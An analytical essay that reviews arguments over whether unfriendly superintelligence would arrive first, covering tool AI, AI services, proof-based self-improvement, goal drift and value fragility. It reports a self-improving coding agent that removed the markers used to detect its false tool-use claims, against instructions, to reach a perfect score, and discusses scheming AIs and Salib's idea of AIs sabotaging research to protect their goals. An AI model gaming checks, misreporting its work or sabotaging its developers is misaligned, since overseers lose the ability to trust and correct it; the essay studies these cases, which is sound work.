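In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), Goertzel recalled a 2010 class at Rutgers University where Anna Salamon, speaking for the institute's side, said that superhuman AI built without an explicit theory of friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she gave the argument about random minds, and he replied that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to give an AI friendly-looking goals and a roughly human-like architecture, raise it in a caring way and integrate it into society.

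Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, agreed that a clear, formal argument for the Scary Idea had never appeared, at least not to his satisfaction, but acknowledged that the idea was a common view at the institute. An unpublished argument may still be good, but it was a weak basis for telling students that disaster was almost certain.

Kaj Sotala, who was doing paid work for the institute, tried to fill the gap later that month in a draft, *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default* (2012). He granted that Goertzel's complaint was valid and argued that even the carefully raised AI would have a very large chance of being unfriendly. People cannot fully define concepts such as happiness, and their behavior is consistent with many versions of each. An AI without human habits of learning would probably settle on a version that differs from ours, and its concepts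 would be too opaque for anyone to check. Sotala thought an AI that got most concepts right but understood time differently might still destroy humanity.

A commenter asked why a superintelligent machine told to "Make people happy" would not work out what its makers meant. Sotala replied that an AI is its programming and does not interpret it from the outside. Similarly, when people get hungry, they do not consider why hunger evolved and then decide whether it is appropriate.

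This answers the commenter well because it separates understanding a goal from having it. It does not show how often a well-trained AI would acquire the wrong concept, or how serious the error would be. Goertzel's plan depends on such errors appearing while a system is still weak enough for people to correct it. His critics at the institute feared that an early system would improve itself beyond correction before anyone had learned enough from it.

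### Tools instead of agents

Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, raised a different possibility when explaining why he would not recommend donating to the institute. He pointed to Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. Users who dislike the route can ignore it or change the settings, and the program is not designed to trick them into taking it.

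Karnofsky called this kind of system a tool. Both a tool and an agent calculate which action would score highest on some measure. An agent then carries out the action, whereas a tool describes it, along with its likely effects and the main alternatives. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can build a very powerful AI that only reports its results.

Such a machine would be neither friendly nor unfriendly in the institute's sense, because it would not pursue anything. It could also arrive before either kind of AI. People could ask it how to make a safe agent and test proposed goals on it before giving them to a machine that acts. Karnofsky thought a tool might take part in self-improvement if the process stopped after a set number of rounds and produced another tool.

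More broadly, he objected that software developers often can't separate intelligence from friendliness in practice. As far as he knew, programmers judged Watson, IBM's quiz-playing system, by whether it gave the answers a well-informed person would give, and they could judge the phone assistant Siri only by how helpful it was. Good behavior might therefore become part of any successful AI without a separate theory. He thought it over 90% likely that the distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would end up seeming meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

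He was equally pessimistic about the institute's own approach. He thought switching on an AI designed to be friendly would have more than a 90% chance of turning out as badly as unfriendly AI, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument that it was friendly. In his experience, complex plans usually fail without feedback, and this one would risk the world on an untested theory.

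Karnofsky considered that somebody might build an agent to gain power and outrun other teams. He granted that using a theory of friendliness would almost certainly slow such a project greatly, so he did not expect a greedy programmer to use one. His remedy was security to stop people from launching unsafe agents. Because he accepted that caution slows development, his position is much closer to Bostrom's than to the claim that there is no race.

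Yudkowsky replied that most software does not wait for approval. A car adjusts its own fuel mixture, and a trading program places orders within microseconds, because asking a person would cost too much or add too little. Approval also means less when nobody can check the answer. If a chess computer recommends a pawn move, the full reason for the move may be a tree of billions of positions. If an AI proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may have to trust that the protein will fold as predicted.

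If the AI simplifies its explanations, it needs a rule for choosing among them. If the rule rewards good results, a false explanation that leads people to act well can beat a true one. If it rewards accurate beliefs, the AI can favor gloomy predictions that come true because people believe them. Yudkowsky concluded that building a safe tool would require most of the same skills as building a safe agent, though he allowed that a tool that did not modify itself would remove one part of the work. His examples also limit Karnofsky's point about Siri, because helpfulness is a good test of an AI only if its users can tell whether it has helped them.

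Karnofsky's own definition points to another weakness. If a tool differs from an agent only in whether its final instruction is to report or to act, anyone with access to the program can turn a tool into an agent by changing that instruction. Tool AI could then give people useful time and advice, but it could also give a careless rival nearly everything needed to build an agent.

Karnofsky (2016) explained his change of view in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He had learned more about reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding actions that lead to good results, and now thought it might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. Deep learning also made it extremely hard to see how a system reached its conclusions. He had noticed that AI researchers were not using his distinction between tools and agents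 to dismiss Bostrom's book. He still saw some potential in tools but a greater risk that they would prove infeasible. He therefore gave his own objection much less weight, although a preference for agents does not by itself make unfriendly agents inevitable.

### Many services, no single winner

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler, an engineer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, developed a more thorough alternative to the single self-improving machine. He described general intelligence as something a large collection of AI services could provide together. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as an AI system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. For example, a translation system returns a text and stops.

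One of the services would develop new services. Some systems might generate training data while others designed software or tested the results, and together they would speed up AI research. Improvements would still lead to further improvements, as in Good's intelligence explosion, but no machine would have to rewrite itself. People could set objectives and monitor the results from outside the research loop, and Drexler thought this need not slow basic research.

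Goal stability would then matter much less. In the original argument, one AI has to keep the same goals through a vast number of changes. In Drexler's model, developers replace one product with another, and each product has only a limited task. Developers can test a new service against older ones or have competing services criticize it.

Drexler expected self-modifying agents to become easier to build but less useful, because AI services could already do the work. If he is right, a dangerous agent would probably appear in a world that already had superintelligent services to detect and oppose it. Hanson's doubts about a sudden local intelligence explosion support a similar conclusion. An unfriendly AI could be the first superintelligent agent without being the first superintelligence, and it might never be able to decide the outcome for everyone.

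Drexler did not regard this world as safe, because services could help people build dangerous agents and could directly strengthen bad actors. A defender of the inevitability argument can add that bounded services will not satisfy everyone. An owner who wants a machine to make money with very little supervision has a reason to prefer an open-ended agent, even if a collection of services would be just as useful to the whole economy.

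Four years later, in *Reframing superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler judged that his model still fitted reality quite well, but he admitted that language models had surprised him. He had imagined specialized systems for specialized tasks, but one general model could translate, summarize, answer medical questions and write code. He wrote that this "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut his argument that a general agent would be too complicated to build. General agents now looked easier to build than he had thought, and he thought people would likely build them.

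Developers now sell general agents that plan and carry out long tasks on computers, so the strongest version of the services view, in which agents remain a minor product because few people need them, looks wrong. Drexler's claim about the AI systems that would surround a superintelligent agent is still open. Developers can run many copies of a general model on limited tasks and use some to check others. Whether those checks would restrain a superintelligent agent depends on how independent the systems are and how far ahead the agent is when it first misbehaves.

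### Where the three views part

Much of the dispute comes down to six questions. The table gives the typical answers, although few writers hold every answer in one column.

| Question | Unfriendly AI almost inevitably comes first | That order is likely but avoidable | There is no such race |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much do stable goals cost? | Enough to slow an AI badly during its early growth | Perhaps a lot, but research can reduce it | Little, because people develop and test each system |
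| How easily do human values get lost? | Almost any error is enough | Errors are dangerous, but people can catch some in time | Not very easily, because AI learns from people |
| Who gains from computing power? | Mainly the careless project | The careless project, unless safety methods use the same power | Both, because much of the work is the same |
| What is the price of alignment? | More than some competitor will pay | An amount that better methods can lower | Low, because users want AI that does what they ask |
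| How large a lead does the winner need? | A small one, if growth is explosive | It depends on the alignment tax and on cooperation | Larger than any one system is likely to get |
| Is first place final? | Yes | Quite possibly | No, because other powerful systems can respond |

The answers affect one another. Even if alignment takes many extra resources, that matters less if the careful project has a long lead, and a long lead matters less if rivals can catch up. Computing power could favor careless projects while alignment still takes few enough resources for the leaders to manage it. Unfriendly superintelligence could also come first for reasons that have very little to do with computing power, such as a company in a hurry skipping an easy safety check.

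## Whether keeping goals stable slows self-improvement

If an AI checks that its goals survive every improvement, how much this slows it down depends on how strict the checks are. Mathematical proof is the strictest standard, and a design from 2003 shows what a self-improving machine that required it would look like.

### A machine that waits for proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that does the rewriting, once it has proved that the rewrite is useful.

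The machine begins with two programs. One deals with the outside world, perhaps rather badly. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own initial code, whatever the designers know about the environment, and a utility function. A typical utility function is the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life:

u = E[r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(end)]

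The searcher generates candidate rewrites and possible proofs. It carries out a rewrite once it proves that switching now gives a higher u than leaving the code alone. Leaving the code alone includes the option of searching further and finding something better, so the machine skips a small gain if waiting would give a higher u.

A Gödel machine keeps its goals stable as a by-product, because it evaluates every rewrite of itself by the utility function it already has. This works for any utility function, so a machine built to maximize paperclips would preserve that goal as strictly as a friendly one would preserve the goal of human welfare. Neither would be safe if its axioms described the world wrongly.

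The drawback is that the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove, even with unlimited computing. A real machine must also find each proof within its limits of time and memory. Schmidhuber was not worried by this restriction, since people cannot do much either when no proof exists. That is hard to accept, because engineers routinely adopt changes on good evidence without proof. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, regard such proofs as impossible in practice for modern AI. For example, a testing tool tuned for one set-up may confuse a coding agent in another, so nobody can prove by logic alone that adding the tool will help.

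### Why a proof-based agent cannot vouch for its successor

Even if proofs took little computation, an AI would face a problem in replacing its own reasoning with something better. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, which approve further ones, like a repeating pattern of tiles. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 is an obstacle to the simplest version.

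Let T be a formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and let □P mean "T proves P". Löb's theorem says:

If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

T can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" only if it can prove P. Suppose T proves this conditional, and add to T the assumption that P is false. The enlarged system then proves that T has no proof of P, which amounts to proving that the enlarged system is consistent. Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. So the enlarged system is inconsistent, which means T proves P.

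Now consider a parent agent that wants to build a child:

1. The parent takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. The child would follow the same rule but find proofs much faster.
3. The parent cannot work out all the child's actions in advance, or it would gain little from building the child. It knows only that the child will have a proof in T that each action is safe.
4. To approve the child, the parent must get from "T proves that this action is safe" to "this action is safe".
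5. By Löb's theorem, T permits that step only for actions that T already proves safe. The parent would have to find those proofs itself, which wastes the child's speed.

One repair is to have the parent reason in a stronger system, T plus an axiom that whatever T proves is true. This parent can trust a child that reasons in T, but the child cannot approve a grandchild that also reasons in T, so the grandchild needs a weaker system. A parent with a hundred such axioms stacked together could approve about a hundred generations, each with weaker mathematics than the last. This is far short of the billion changes in Yudkowsky's desired case. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle but considered them only partial solutions.

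Relaxing the rule carelessly causes the opposite problem. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, showed that in one formal model a naive agent either cannot justify an obviously safe rewrite or can put off an important task forever. The procrastinating agent reasons each day that its future self will do the task, so it never has to act today.

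Researchers call the wider problem Vingean reflection, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who argued that people cannot foresee in detail what a more intelligent mind will do. An agent has to decide whether to trust such a mind without that foresight. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, by Soares and Fallenstein, lists this among four problems in designing highly reliable agents. The difficulty arises because a self-modifying AI has to reason about itself. Traditional models of rational action, as *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains, put the agent outside its environment, where it never has to reason about its own parts.

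But Löb's theorem restricts agents that demand certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason in probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents would preserve themselves, but the paper sketches basic results of that kind for agents that maximize expected utility. After twelve years, the theory has produced sketches about idealized agents that are not much like trained neural networks. This is decent evidence that friendliness theory advances slowly, but much weaker evidence that a careful AI would improve slowly, since it could accept a low risk of goal drift instead of requiring none.

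### How small the risk has to be

If each change has an independent chance p of corrupting the goals, the probability that they survive n changes is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. For small p this is close to e<sup>−pn</sup>, so it depends almost entirely on the product pn.

| Risk per change | Number of changes | Chance that the goals survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 10 | 60% |
| 1 in 200 | 10 | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 90% |
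| 1 in a million | 1 billion | e<sup>−1000</sup>, or practically zero |

The last row is the reason Yudkowsky wanted proofs. The second row suggests a possible solution, which a commenter proposed under his 2013 post on economic growth. A friendly AI might design an entirely new successor and transfer its values to it, doing this only a few times, instead of learning to modify itself safely a billion times. It would avoid constant self-modification because, like us, it would know that it didn't know how to do that safely.

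With fewer changes, the acceptable risk per change is high enough to test. Showing with 95% confidence that a risk is below 1 in 200 takes about 600 trials without a failure, while showing that it is below 1 in 20 billion takes about 60 billion. The commenter's plan still depends on a general method for transferring values, which he expected to be harder to find than a theory of stable self-improvement. Replacing a whole mind once is also likely to be riskier than making one small edit. Finally, the trials would have to resemble the real transfer, which is difficult if the successor is more capable than anything tested before.

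The result also depends heavily on the formula's assumptions. If an outside check catches and reverses 99 of every 100 bad changes, a project with a risk of 1 in 1,000 per change can make 10,000 changes and still have about a 90% chance of keeping its goals, compared with about 0.005% without the check. If each improvement makes the AI better enough at checking to halve the risk of the next change, an initial risk of 1% adds up to no more than 2% over any number of changes. But the risk could also rise as the changes become more radical, and if the checking method has a hidden flaw, repeatedly testing the same kind of change won't reveal it.

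How much the checks slow an AI down depends on how long they take compared with finding an improvement. Suppose an AI needs a week to find each of 20 improvements. If every check takes a day, it finishes in 160 days instead of 140. If every check takes ten weeks, it finishes in 220 weeks instead of 20. A head start could easily make up for the first delay, but probably not the second. Löb's theorem and the drift formula don't determine which case is closer to the truth.

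### The same brake on unfriendly AI

An unfriendly AI has the same reason as a friendly one to protect its goals. On this basis, the law professor Peter Salib argued in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reason not to, because an improved AI threatens the original in the same way that superhuman AI threatens people. He says readers can treat an AI's "reasons" and "fears" as metaphors for how a goal-seeking system behaves.

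Salib considers several ways an AI might pass on its goals. An AI trained to make paperclips could copy its training objective into a stronger successor, but if that objective rewards each AI only for its own paperclips, the two would compete for steel. It could instead tie both AIs to a single shared objective, but training may have taught the first AI to value something that merely accompanied success, such as bending metal. The successor might discover that casting paperclips is more efficient and come to value casting. It would then do better on the shared objective, but the first AI would see the change as a disaster because it values bending.

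This failure, goal misgeneralization, occurs in real systems. Salib describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to open chests with keys in environments where chests always outnumbered keys. When they put it in one with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest. An AI also cannot easily copy its real goals into a successor, because training spreads them across billions of numbers that nobody can interpret, so it faces roughly the same alignment problem as its makers. Commenters objected that an AI could modify itself gradually instead of building a separate successor. Salib replied that the changed AI would want to keep its new goals, and that the original could catch the change in time only if it understood its own workings well enough to monitor them.

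Salib argues that whether an AI pauses self-improvement depends on the order in which it becomes able to improve itself, recognize the danger of doing so, and align an improved version. He thinks AI will most likely recognize the danger first and solve alignment last, since most people can follow the argument about danger, few can advance AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that AIs of roughly human ability would wait, leading to a plateau at that level instead of a takeoff, "at least if the AIs have any say".

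The argument depends heavily on that condition. Today people decide which models to train, and Salib admits that they might push AI to superhuman levels whatever the AIs prefer. He suggests that a few AIs could cooperate to stop this, even by sabotaging research. An AI might also choose to improve itself despite the risk to its goals. If it expects its developers to replace it next year with a model that has unrelated goals, staying as it is will not preserve its goals for long, and a successor with even a 30% chance of keeping them would be better.

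A simpler way for an AI to improve is to get faster hardware and keep its software, which Salib considers relatively low-risk. He notes that the AI might have to build a chip factory, which people would probably notice. An AI that can rent or steal computers would need much less than a factory.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, rather than plateau, since more intelligence helps with almost any goal. They imagine an AI that learns to understand its own tangle of numbers, or designs a successor that is easier to understand. Such an AI would already have solved much of the problem that makes Salib's AI wait, so both predictions could be right, about different stages.

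Even a weaker version of Salib's argument undermines premise 5, the claim that an AI that skips goal checks improves faster. If friendly and unfriendly AIs both have to wait for the same solution, the wait gives neither an advantage. The friendly AI's wait may even be shorter, because it can ask its makers to inspect a proposed change, whereas an unfriendly AI that is hiding its goals has to work alone. A simple goal would be easier to preserve than a complex one if it were written out as a formula, but an AI that learned its goals in training may not have a simple one, even if its makers set it a simple task.

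### How long carelessness lasts

The need to keep its goals stable won't slow an AI's self-improvement if the AI does not recognize the danger to its goals, or if it has no goals concerning its successors. Salib thinks AIs would fail to recognize the danger only briefly, if at all, because GPT-4 could already explain it. However, an AI that can explain the danger may not act on it. A language model that helps its developers build its replacement may just be doing the task they set. Salib considers such tool-like systems a serious danger but leaves them out of his argument because they are not rational agents improving themselves for their own ends. They must be included here because the unstable-goal path requires only that nobody protects the goals.

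Competition might prolong this stage. If some AIs improve freely while others hold back to protect their goals, developers who want capability will keep using the first kind. If an AI becomes cautious, they can replace it with one that is not.

Suppose each improvement takes an AI four weeks to find and two weeks to check. A careful AI that checks every improvement completes 20 in 120 weeks, while one that never checks needs 80 weeks. An AI that starts checking after the fifth improvement needs 110 weeks, so it finishes only ten weeks ahead of the careful AI instead of 40.

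The result is very different if progress accelerates. Suppose the first improvement takes four weeks, the second two, the third one, and so on, with each check again taking half as long as the search. The careful AI now needs about twelve weeks, and the one that never checks needs about eight. The AI that starts checking after the fifth improvement finishes in just over eight weeks, because the first five improvements take up nearly all the time, so it keeps almost the whole four-week lead. A brief careless period can therefore be enough in an intelligence explosion, although a careful project that started five weeks earlier would still win. If progress is steady, the careless period has to last much longer.

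### Learning that undermines a goal

These calculations assume that an AI trying to keep its goals can do so if it checks its code. The physicist Max Tegmark doubted this in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence: the Physics Challenge* (2014). He pointed out that an AI has a reason to improve its model of the world as well as its software, and that a better model may show that its goal makes no sense. His example is an AI that tries to maximize the number of people whose souls go to heaven. It starts by encouraging compassion and church attendance. Then it reaches a complete scientific understanding of people and finds that there are no souls, which leaves it without a usable goal even though nobody has altered its code.

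Tegmark thought the same could happen to a goal such as maximizing the meaningfulness of human life. He was certain only that goals based on physical quantities, such as entropy or computing capacity, would stay well defined however much an AI learned, and he saw no reason to expect any of those goals to protect humanity. If he is right, friendly AI is at a disadvantage because its goals have to use human concepts that may stop being well defined, while some unfriendly goals would stay well defined whatever is discovered in physics.

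His other argument is less convincing. He compares the goal people give an AI to the goal evolution gave people. Evolution selected us for passing on our genes, yet we use contraceptives even though we understand this. But as Tegmark himself says, people feel loyal to their feelings, not their genes. We never had the goal of passing on our genes; evolution gave us desires that used to serve it. The comparison is therefore better evidence that training can instill the wrong goal than that an AI will abandon the right goal once it understands it.

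The example of the souls remains valid, but it does not show that a friendly AI must stop or go wrong. The 2001 introduction to friendliness proposed an AI that treats its goals as correctable guesses about what people want. Such an AI could ask what people cared about when they talked about souls, though this would take time and judgment, and the answer might be disputed. An unfriendly AI that learned its goals through training would often have the same problem, since its goals may also depend on crude concepts. An AI whose goal is to maximize entropy would not have this problem, but developers have little reason to build one.

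### Testing in place of proof

The Darwin Gödel Machine of Zhang and colleagues keeps Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself, but accepts changes based on tests instead of requiring proof. It starts with one simple coding agent, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favoring those that score well and have few offspring. A second model reads the records of the parent's failures and proposes one improvement. The parent then writes that improvement into its own code, and the system tests the new agent on coding. Every new agent that can still edit code goes into the archive, even if its score has dropped.

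After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems that the researchers used from SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues, up from 20% for the first agent. In a separate run, the score on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvement carried over when the researchers switched both agents to a newer model, with the first agent solving 19% of SWE-bench problems and the best 59.5%. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Versions without self-improvement or without the archive cost about $10,000 each and did worse.

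Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents. A rule that admitted only immediate improvements would have discarded both and all their descendants, including the best agent. Strict checks can therefore prevent later improvements as well as take time. But the experiment provides little direct evidence about goals, because the underlying language model stayed frozen. The agents changed their tools and working methods, but not whatever values the model had. The system also could not edit the procedure for choosing parents and keeping the archive.

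A smaller experiment by the same researchers shows how testing can fail. Their model sometimes claimed to have used a tool when it had not. Zhang and colleagues set the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix this, and scored its agents using special markers that recorded each real use of a tool. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 without cheating. Another reached a perfect score after only two modifications in its line of descent by removing the markers, so that the detector of false claims had nothing to find, even though the researchers had instructed it not to change them. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they found that this kind of cheating was more frequent when they left the code visible.

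One case on three test problems cannot establish a rate. But it is a small working example of the shortcut that worries people about the unstable-goal path, because the dishonest agent quickly got a better score. It also suggests that a check works best when the system being tested cannot access it. Keeping checks out of reach may become harder. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that two related systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. This may find better agents, but it still selects them for performance.

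### Safety losses in agents that improve themselves

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) looks more directly at what happens to safe behavior when agents improve by retraining their model, collecting memories, making tools or rearranging their working steps. In most tests, nobody tried to make the agent unsafe. The agent improved at ordinary tasks, and the researchers then tested how it handled dangerous ones.

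The retraining experiments used models that invent their own coding problems and learn by solving them. Safety declined in every model tested. In two of the models, safety was measured every ten steps over 200 training steps, and it gradually trended downward. The decline did not require harmful training data.

Memory had a larger effect in one case. A coding agent built on a large Qwen model initially refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. It then spent three rounds solving software problems and writing down useful strategies. With those strategies in its memory, it refused 54.4% of the requests and produced working harmful code for 20.6%, up from 0.6%, although its model had not changed. In another test, a customer service agent behaved steadily for about 50 rounds and then deteriorated suddenly. It had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds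 earn high ratings.

The researchers also used an automatic search to improve how several copies of a model worked together on coding tasks. After 20 rounds, the group's refusal rate had fallen from 36.3% to 5.6%. The improved arrangement looked harmless because it only produced three answers and combined them, but it tended to prefer the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request was often the most harmful.

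Agents also did poorly with tools. Those that made a tool for one task and reused it in a risky setting acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average across eight models. This is not evidence of drift, because there was no earlier, safer version of those agents for comparison. The figure mainly shows that the agents wrote careless code.

These experiments suggest that the drift formula, which assumes independent, one-in-a-million accidents, is the wrong model for present systems. The losses were large, came after a few rounds or a few hundred steps, and all went in the same direction, because the process rewarded performance on tasks but not caution. However, refusing harmful requests is only a rough sign of an AI's goals, and an agent can stop refusing without acquiring a hostile aim. The test was also biased toward a bad result in one respect, since a serious developer would measure safety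 during the process instead of waiting until the end.

Some simple repairs helped. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%. A short round of safety training raised one retrained model's safety score from 59.5% to 62.75%, but required extra computing. A safety reminder in the automatically improved arrangement raised its refusal rate from 5.6% to 13.1%. Adding a sentence to an agent's instructions takes almost no effort or computing, so at least part of the loss is easy to undo. But none of these repairs restored safety to its original level, and it is still unknown how much computing a full repair would require or how much it would reduce performance.

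## Whether human values could survive by chance

The agents in Shao and colleagues' tests lost some of their caution. How much that matters depends on how much of a value system an AI can lose before the outcome is bad. If a superintelligence with 95% of human values would create a future 95% as good as the best one, a careless project might get a decent result by luck. Premise 2 of the inevitability argument contradicts this, and the usual reason given for it is that human values are complex and fragile.

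### Complex and fragile

Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that a future would contain almost nothing of worth unless it was shaped by goals inherited, reliably and in detail, from human morals. He would have been happy with a future of strange beings who trade unimaginable goods and enjoy things he could never understand, but he thought that even this future depends on values that people have and most possible minds would lack.

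In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI has nearly every human value except boredom, the wish not to keep doing the same thing. It might find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. Another AI might value the feelings of discovery and friendship without caring whether it had discovered anything or had any friends. A third might value everything except conscious experience and make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky admitted he did not know whether this was possible.

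One objection is that boredom is useful, since an AI that never tries anything new will miss better options. Yudkowsky replied that this justifies exploring only as long as the benefits outweigh the resources used. After that, most goal-seeking systems would repeat the best option they had found. People want novelty for its own sake because evolution happened to make them that way. This seems right, although in a large universe exploration could remain worthwhile for a very long time.

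Yudkowsky's *Complexity of value* (2016) separates three claims. The first is that human values contain many independent facts that no simple rule generates. The second is that no short instruction to an AI would happen to produce good outcomes. The third is that value is fragile, so a slightly wrong specification can lose nearly all of it. If an exact definition of worthwhile happiness took 1,000 bytes, an AI with 950 of them might produce none of the value instead of 95%. Similarly, dialing nine of a phone number's ten digits correctly does not connect you to someone 90% like your friend.

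The evidence that human values are complex is mostly a list, compiled by the philosopher William Frankena, of things that many cultures value for their own sake, such as health, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. These values don't seem to reduce to one another. Freedom often makes people happier, so an AI whose only goal was happiness might give people a little more freedom if it could do nothing else. With enough power, it could produce brains set permanently to maximum happiness, and it would no longer have a reason to provide freedom.

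Yudkowsky also argued that most strings of 1,000 bytes cannot be compressed, so we should expect the same of human values. This argument is weaker because human values are not a randomly chosen string. Evolution and culture produced them, and both leave patterns. He allowed that a very small program might in principle find something like human values by re-running evolution until a species like ours appeared. That would take an infeasible amount of computing and would create and discard about a hundred billion intelligent species along the way. The practical claim is therefore that no short description of human values works with feasible computing and ethically acceptable methods.

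The claim also applies only to an AI that must be complete when its makers finish it, without learning anything more from people. It is a good argument against writing an AI's goals by hand. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed instead that simple machines learn to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and that designers then hard-wire what those machines had learned as the values of more intelligent ones. Yudkowsky objected that such an AI might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. In *Magical Categories*, he recalled Hibbard's indignant reply that people able to build a superintelligence would also be able to build a recognizer that such pictures could not fool.

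Hibbard was right that machines would become very good at recognizing faces. But a recognizer that is accurate on ordinary faces can still be badly wrong about objects nobody has photographed, and an AI searching for the highest possible score has a reason to look for such objects.

Yudkowsky's *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), a short version of a longer paper, describes building friendly AI as a solvable problem, though without a simple solution, and recommends starting with detailed learning from human values. Developers now train models on an enormous written record of what people want, praise and regret, which at least resembles that advice. The dispute has therefore moved from whether anyone can write down human values to whether models learn enough of them in training.

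### The counting argument

LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* argues that a random AI is highly unlikely to have human values because they take a lot of information to specify. Suppose specifying a value system takes b independent choices between two options, and every choice has to be right. A random draw then succeeds with probability 2<sup>−b</sup>. If training gets each choice right with probability q instead of one half, the probability of success is q<sup>b</sup>.

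| Choices needed (b) | Random draw | Each choice 99% likely to be right | Each choice 99.9% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | about 1 in 10<sup>30</sup> | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 10<sup>301</sup> | 0.004% | 37% |
| 8,000 (1,000 bytes) | about 1 in 10<sup>2408</sup> | practically zero | 0.03% |

Human values have almost no chance of surviving a random draw in any row except perhaps the first. But as Goertzel told his critics, nobody is proposing to build a random mind. Once training does better than chance, their survival depends on the number of choices, how accurate training is, and whether the choices are independent.

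The choices that make up human values may not be independent. A child who learns to care about other people's pain does not need separate lessons about kicking, burning and poisoning them. If one underlying disposition settles 100 of the choices, training has to get one thing right instead of 100.

The formula also treats every error as fatal. *Value is Fragile* claims only that there is more than one thing whose loss alone would destroy all value, and expressly denies that every loss would. If only ten of the 8,000 choices are critical, and training gets each of those right with probability 99.9%, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 99% instead of 0.03%. The argument can therefore produce almost any probability, depending on quantities that nobody has measured.

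### Why training is not a random draw

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, dispute the inference from "more numerous" to "more likely". They respond to a related argument about scheming, which is when an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue some other goal later. That argument holds that schemers can have almost any goal while honest AIs need fairly specific ones, so training should usually produce a schemer.

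They answer with a parody of the counting argument. Researchers trained a neural network to add two numbers of up to four digits, using 992 of the 100 million possible problems. A vast number of functions solve those 992 problems, and nearly all of them give nonsense for the rest. By the same reasoning, the network should memorize its examples and fail on new problems, but such networks learn to add.

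Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that bad solutions exist by rewarding a network for doing badly on data outside its training set. The resulting networks were almost perfect on the training data but hardly better than chance on new data. They lay close to the good solution that ordinary training found, which scored 98.5%. Training strongly favors some solutions over others, and counting the possible solutions doesn't account for that.

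The idea of a random goal also has no definite meaning until someone specifies how the goal is drawn. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, a nineteenth-century puzzle about the chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The chance is one third if you choose the chord's two endpoints at random, one half if you choose its midpoint at random along a random radius, and one quarter if you choose its midpoint at random anywhere in the circle.

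A commenter replied that friendly goals would have a tiny share under almost any sensible way of sampling goals at random. The post's author answered that only a minute fraction of the DNA sequences that could produce an organism at least as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet selection made legs common. Earlier in the exchange, the commenter had offered some numbers that he said were only illustrative. He put the odds that a random superintelligent network would be friendly at about one in 10<sup>9999</sup>, then raised the chance to around 20% if its makers had first trained it on human data, and to maybe 50% after further training. If training can move the odds through thousands of orders of magnitude, the initial count contributes very little to the final estimate. Although the commenter was defending counting arguments, a 50% chance of friendliness would not make unfriendly AI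 almost inevitable.

A better version of the argument weights each outcome by how readily training produces it. More settings of a network's internal numbers produce simple functions than complicated ones, so simple functions get more weight. This explains why networks learn addition. But training may still not produce the intended goal, because a different goal may be the simplest one that fits the training.

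Goals also differ from addition in that a capable AI with almost any long-term goal has a reason to give the answers its trainers want, while a network that has learned the wrong rule for addition has no reason to imitate the right one. Good behavior in training is therefore weak evidence about which goal the AI has. I think this is the strongest reply to Belrose and Pope, but it assumes that the AI already has long-term goals and understands its situation before training has finished shaping its values.

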